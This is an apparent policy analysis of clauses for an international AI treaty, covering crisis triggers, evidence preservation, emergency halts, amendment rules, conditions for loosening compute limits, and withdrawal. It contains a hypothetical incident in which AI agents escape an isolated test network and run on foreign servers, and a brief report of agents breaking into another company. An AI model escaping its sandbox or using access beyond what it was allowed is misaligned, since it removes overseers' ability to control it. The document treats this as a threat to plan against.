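Assuming that errors are independent, the combination in the last row acts early and misses fewer crises than either quick trigger. But its false alarms would stop work for about 35 days a year, which no government would accept. Suppose the threshold required two separate warning signs, and so flagged only 1% of harmless incidents but missed 70% of real crises. The combination would then cause about three false halts a year, lasting nine days in total, and would miss 35% of real crises.

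Harmless incidents far outnumber real crises, so even a carefully designed trigger will mostly stop harmless work. A treaty should therefore let a single warning sign activate duties that impose little burden, such as alerting other states and saving records, but require stronger evidence before work must stop.

Governments may also disagree about whether anyone has crossed the threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* warns that such disputes can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. It also notes that AI companies publish different danger thresholds that outsiders can't reliably check. The treaty should specify what happens during a dispute. If the halt stays in force until the experts vote, a government gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

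Companies could also game automatic triggers by training just below a threshold or skipping a test that might reveal a dangerous ability. A vaguer trigger, such as "serious danger", is harder to game but easier to dispute. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, as Gomez and colleagues describe them, offer a compromise. They use several measures, including whether a failure affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or reaches at least two member states. Firms must also add together incidents with the same cause, so they can't avoid the rules by reporting one large failure as many small ones.

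### Duties in the first days

A duty to notify should have two stages, because the people who detect a problem rarely know its cause. The first alert could contain only the time, the type of system, the countries it may have reached and the traces to look for. An explanation could follow a day or two later. To encourage candour, the treaty could state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's code of practice includes this principle, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

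Companies would also have to preserve evidence, including activity logs, any messages between AI agents and a copy of the model from the time of the incident. Engineers can easily destroy this evidence while repairing a system. The company could send other governments a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters them. Investigators could later confirm that the records had not been altered, without the company having to reveal their contents during the emergency. International aviation rules already require investigations of near misses, to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame.

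The duty to halt should start with the model involved and extend to similar work elsewhere only if evidence suggests a shared danger. The agreement should require a minimum level of assistance, unlike the 1986 nuclear convention, which lets a state refuse to help. It could require every party to search its own networks, disconnect servers that an escaped model is using, and share any software fix it has.

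These duties depend on one another. In a pilot exercise, *Capability-Based Planning* found that some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 government capabilities it rated, so one gap could make the whole response fail. The ratings came from a small research team and covered 13 of 65 capabilities, but the conclusion is plausible, since a prompt warning achieves little if nobody in the receiving country has the authority to disconnect a server.

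The treaty also needs its own remedy for violations, because the default one is slow. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets any party suspend its own duties if another party's serious breach radically changes everyone's position, as cheating on an AI halt might. But Article 65 normally requires three months' notice first, except in cases of "special urgency", which governments could dispute. A clause letting parties resume halted AI work once inspectors have confirmed a violation would avoid that dispute.

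### Changing technical limits without a new treaty

Numerical limits in an AI treaty will go out of date quickly. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. After two or three amendments, the United States and China could be bound by different limits.

The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten the timetable for cutting gases it already covers without ratification. If they fail to reach consensus, they can do so by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all parties six months later. Adding new gases requires ratification, which is one reason the Kigali Amendment took so long. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the treaty's council recommends a technical change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days later.

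Both methods would work for annual updates but would be too slow in a crisis. The emergency changes in MIRI's draft, which lapse after thirty days unless the leading powers approve them, would be quick enough. Drafters could make them easier to accept by capping their size, for example at a factor of ten in either direction. Larger changes would need a formal amendment, so a legislature that ratified the treaty would know roughly what it had agreed to.

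### A hypothetical incident from first alert to day 90

The sample clauses below combine these ideas. All the time limits are illustrative, and they run from the moment the company discovers the problem.

| Deadline | What the clauses require |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The company shuts down the model, saves its records and tells its government |
| 4 hours | The government alerts the treaty's secretariat and every state that may be affected |
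| 12 hours | Those states search their networks and disconnect servers the model is using |
| 24 hours | If there are two separate warning signs, all parties halt work on the same type of system |
| Day 3 | The halt ends unless five of seven experts vote to keep it |
| Day 14 | The halt ends unless the United States, China and two thirds of the other parties extend it |
| Day 45 | The halt ends unless the same majority extends it again |
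| Day 90 | The halt ends, and nobody can extend it |

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday in December, engineers at a Californian company discover that AI agents have left an isolated network during a test of their hacking skills. By 11 a.m. the company has shut down the model, copied its logs and called the responsible US agency. Nobody knows whether other copies are running. At 1 p.m. the agency alerts the secretariat and the duty officer in Beijing, where it is 5 a.m. on Tuesday.

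That evening, a Chinese port operator finds the agents' traces in its systems, and a cloud company in Singapore disconnects two servers running copies of the model. These events complete two separate signs: the developer has lost control, and the agents are active in other countries. The halt begins automatically on Tuesday at 9 a.m. California time. Companies in every member state stop training and testing autonomous hacking agents, but they can still serve customers and train other models. Nobody can yet reliably verify such a narrow halt from a chip's activity, so the treaty would have to confine work on hacking agents to registered buildings where inspectors could see the power switched off.

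The seven experts, two American, two Chinese and three from elsewhere, have until Thursday morning to vote. They vote to keep the halt because nobody can explain how the agents escaped. By day 10 the company has found the flaw, and other developers have checked their own test networks for it. On day 14 the parties let most of the halt lapse and extend it only for the original model, which stays off while outside testers try to repeat the escape. They extend it once more on day 45, and it ends on day 90. If the US government still considered the model dangerous, it would have to act under its own laws.

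The sequence depends on the company noticing the intrusion. OpenAI raised the alarm eight days after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and with a similar delay here, the first alert would have come long after the damage. A victim's government should therefore be able to trigger the deadline with its own evidence. If the port operator had found the intruders first, Beijing could have sent the alert, and Washington would have had the same two hours to order the company to shut down the model and save its records.

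The expert vote would be the hardest clause to negotiate. Three outsiders and two Chinese experts could prolong a halt against American wishes, and three outsiders and two American experts could do the same against Chinese wishes. If the clause required at least one vote from each side, a government that controlled its experts could end any halt on day 3. The sample clauses limit the problem by giving both powers a veto from day 14, so either would lose at most thirteen days of work to a halt it opposed.

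### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

An end date does little if the people who hold the emergency power can renew it themselves. In November 1979, President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but American presidents kept renewing the emergency every year for decades because it supported sanctions they wanted to keep.

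A halt on AI work would attract similar support. Lagging companies might want their rivals to stay idle, and a security agency might want to keep its access to a laboratory's logs. The sample clauses guard against this by requiring the consent of the states that bear most of the cost and by setting a date after which nobody can renew the halt. The treaty should also require governments to return or delete commercial data they collected in the emergency, since the surveillance that came with a halt can continue after it ends.

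This protection would also let either power end a halt on day 14 while copies of the model were still spreading. Anyone who thinks the first severe crisis could be irreversible will find that unacceptable. But a 14-day halt is better than none, and the United States and China would probably never sign a treaty that let other states keep their laboratories closed indefinitely.

### When lasting limits should loosen

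A standing limit on training is harder to end well than an emergency halt. The halt can end on a set date, but the parties want the limit to last until AI is safe enough and no longer. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which include START and the Paris Agreement, lists conditions that would end the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose.

Finke assumes a compute ceiling that NATO's members and China have accepted, and calls any test for raising it a "relaxation condition." Finke judges these conditions by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it tracks the danger even when companies work hard to satisfy it on paper. It is verifiable if there is no doubt about whether the parties have met it. It preserves sovereignty if a government has a plausible way out when its own assessment changes. It has precedent if similar conditions have worked before.

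| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A date set in advance | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
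| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgments, but they show why the choice is difficult. A date is easy to check but is unrelated to whether AI has become safer. Progress in preparedness, meaning better safety research and stronger societal defences, is closest to what the parties care about, though they would need experts to assess it and might not accept the experts' conclusions. Finke thinks governments that feared AI as much as 1960s governments feared nuclear war would care most about accuracy, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

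Conditions for relaxing the limits can be gamed as well. If the limits stay until incidents stop, someone who wants to keep them can cause another incident. If they end when a system passes a safety test, companies will concentrate on that test. In one trial Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

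Finke proposes postponing the choice. The limits would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control, and the parties would have to approve these conditions. If the parties could not agree by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

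Some evidence suggests that a fixed term makes agreement easier. In a random sample of treaties, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that those without one took twice as long to negotiate. This may be because states use fixed terms for easier subjects, but a government is also likely to argue less over a promise that will expire. The typical international agreement has both a fixed term and a withdrawal clause, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the introduction to a 2016 book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos.

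The weak point of Finke's plan is the default that applies if the parties can't agree. If the agreement ends unless they extend it, a government that wants to race only has to reject every condition for five years. If it continued by default, a government that wanted permanent limits could get them by rejecting every condition too. Drafters could set a default between the two, such as a ceiling that rises by a fixed factor each year until the parties agree on something better. Neither side would get everything it wanted by refusing to negotiate.

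### Leaving the agreement

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty as its terms allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 56 would probably not allow a state to leave a treaty limiting AI. Helfer recounts in *Terminating Treaties* that Humphrey Waldock, who drafted an early version of the article, listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely.

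Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. Finke suggests that this might apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. The argument looks weak because everyone negotiating such a treaty would foresee that possibility. Courts have also been strict. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use this ground to end a treaty on building dams on the Danube, although communism had since collapsed in both signatory countries.

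These default rules make leaving so difficult that governments would want their own withdrawal clause. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal for "extraordinary events", a phrase from nuclear treaties, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outside state that was far behind acquires enough chips to match the members' training limit and starts building a data centre to house them. If members give notice when construction begins, they should be free to respond by the time it ends. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but one frontier facility was ready in about four, so Finke uses the shorter time.

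Four months' notice is fairly short by ordinary standards. It falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), so about seven in ten require longer. Helfer reports that twelve and six months are the most common periods. Arms control treaties often allow shorter notice, and New START required three months.

Finke's calculation protects members against an outsider, but it leaves out what they need when a member withdraws. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months to prepare while the United States remained fully bound. An American company could use that time to build, hire and plan, then begin a forbidden training run the day after the notice period ended. With existing data centres, a breakout might take only weeks. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically build frontier AI, and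 would probably accept a longer notice period if monitoring could reveal an outsider's plans earlier.

Scher and colleagues go much further in MIRI's draft. A departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters and spend its notice period helping the other members confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI. They could act against it if it resumed development. Scher and colleagues also suggest keeping important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. These terms would protect the remaining members well, but a government that had decided to leave might find it easier to break the treaty than to follow the procedure.

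Researchers disagree about whether easy exit helps or harms cooperation. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy, which persuades more states to join and lets them promise more. An economic model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* implies instead that states should commit to less when a partner might leave. In an AI treaty, both could be true of different duties. Easy exit would do little harm to a duty to warn other states, because a state that leaves can rejoin. It would do much more harm to a limit on training, because one departure could restart the AI race.

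The most serious objection is that governments will be most tempted to withdraw when the limits matter most, such as when a rival seems close to a breakthrough. A notice period helps more in a fast-onset crisis than in a slow race. A four-month notice period is longer than the 90-day emergency in the sample clauses, so no state could lawfully escape a halt by giving notice after it began.

Drafters could also close the gap for a state that had given notice earlier. Under the Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims, a state that announces its withdrawal while at war remains bound until peace has returned. An AI treaty could likewise postpone any withdrawal until a current halt had ended. It should also require a state that cancels its notice to serve a new, full notice period if it later decides to withdraw. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty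 in 1993 with one day of the notice period left, and ten years later claimed that it needed to wait only one more day.

No clause can keep a government in a treaty if it believes its survival is at stake, but leaving still has consequences. Schmidt, a political scientist who studied treaties registered with the UN, found that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the remaining members ratify fewer agreements with that state. Withdrawals are also uncommon. By Helfer's account, states had left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral agreements registered between 1945 and 2004. But few of those agreements required a great power to give up something it thought might decide its future, and the closest comparisons are treaties that great powers did leave. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited its battleships, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic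 Missile Treaty in 2002. Both waited out the notice period, which gave the other parties time to prepare, but those parties didn't have enough influence to change either government's mind.
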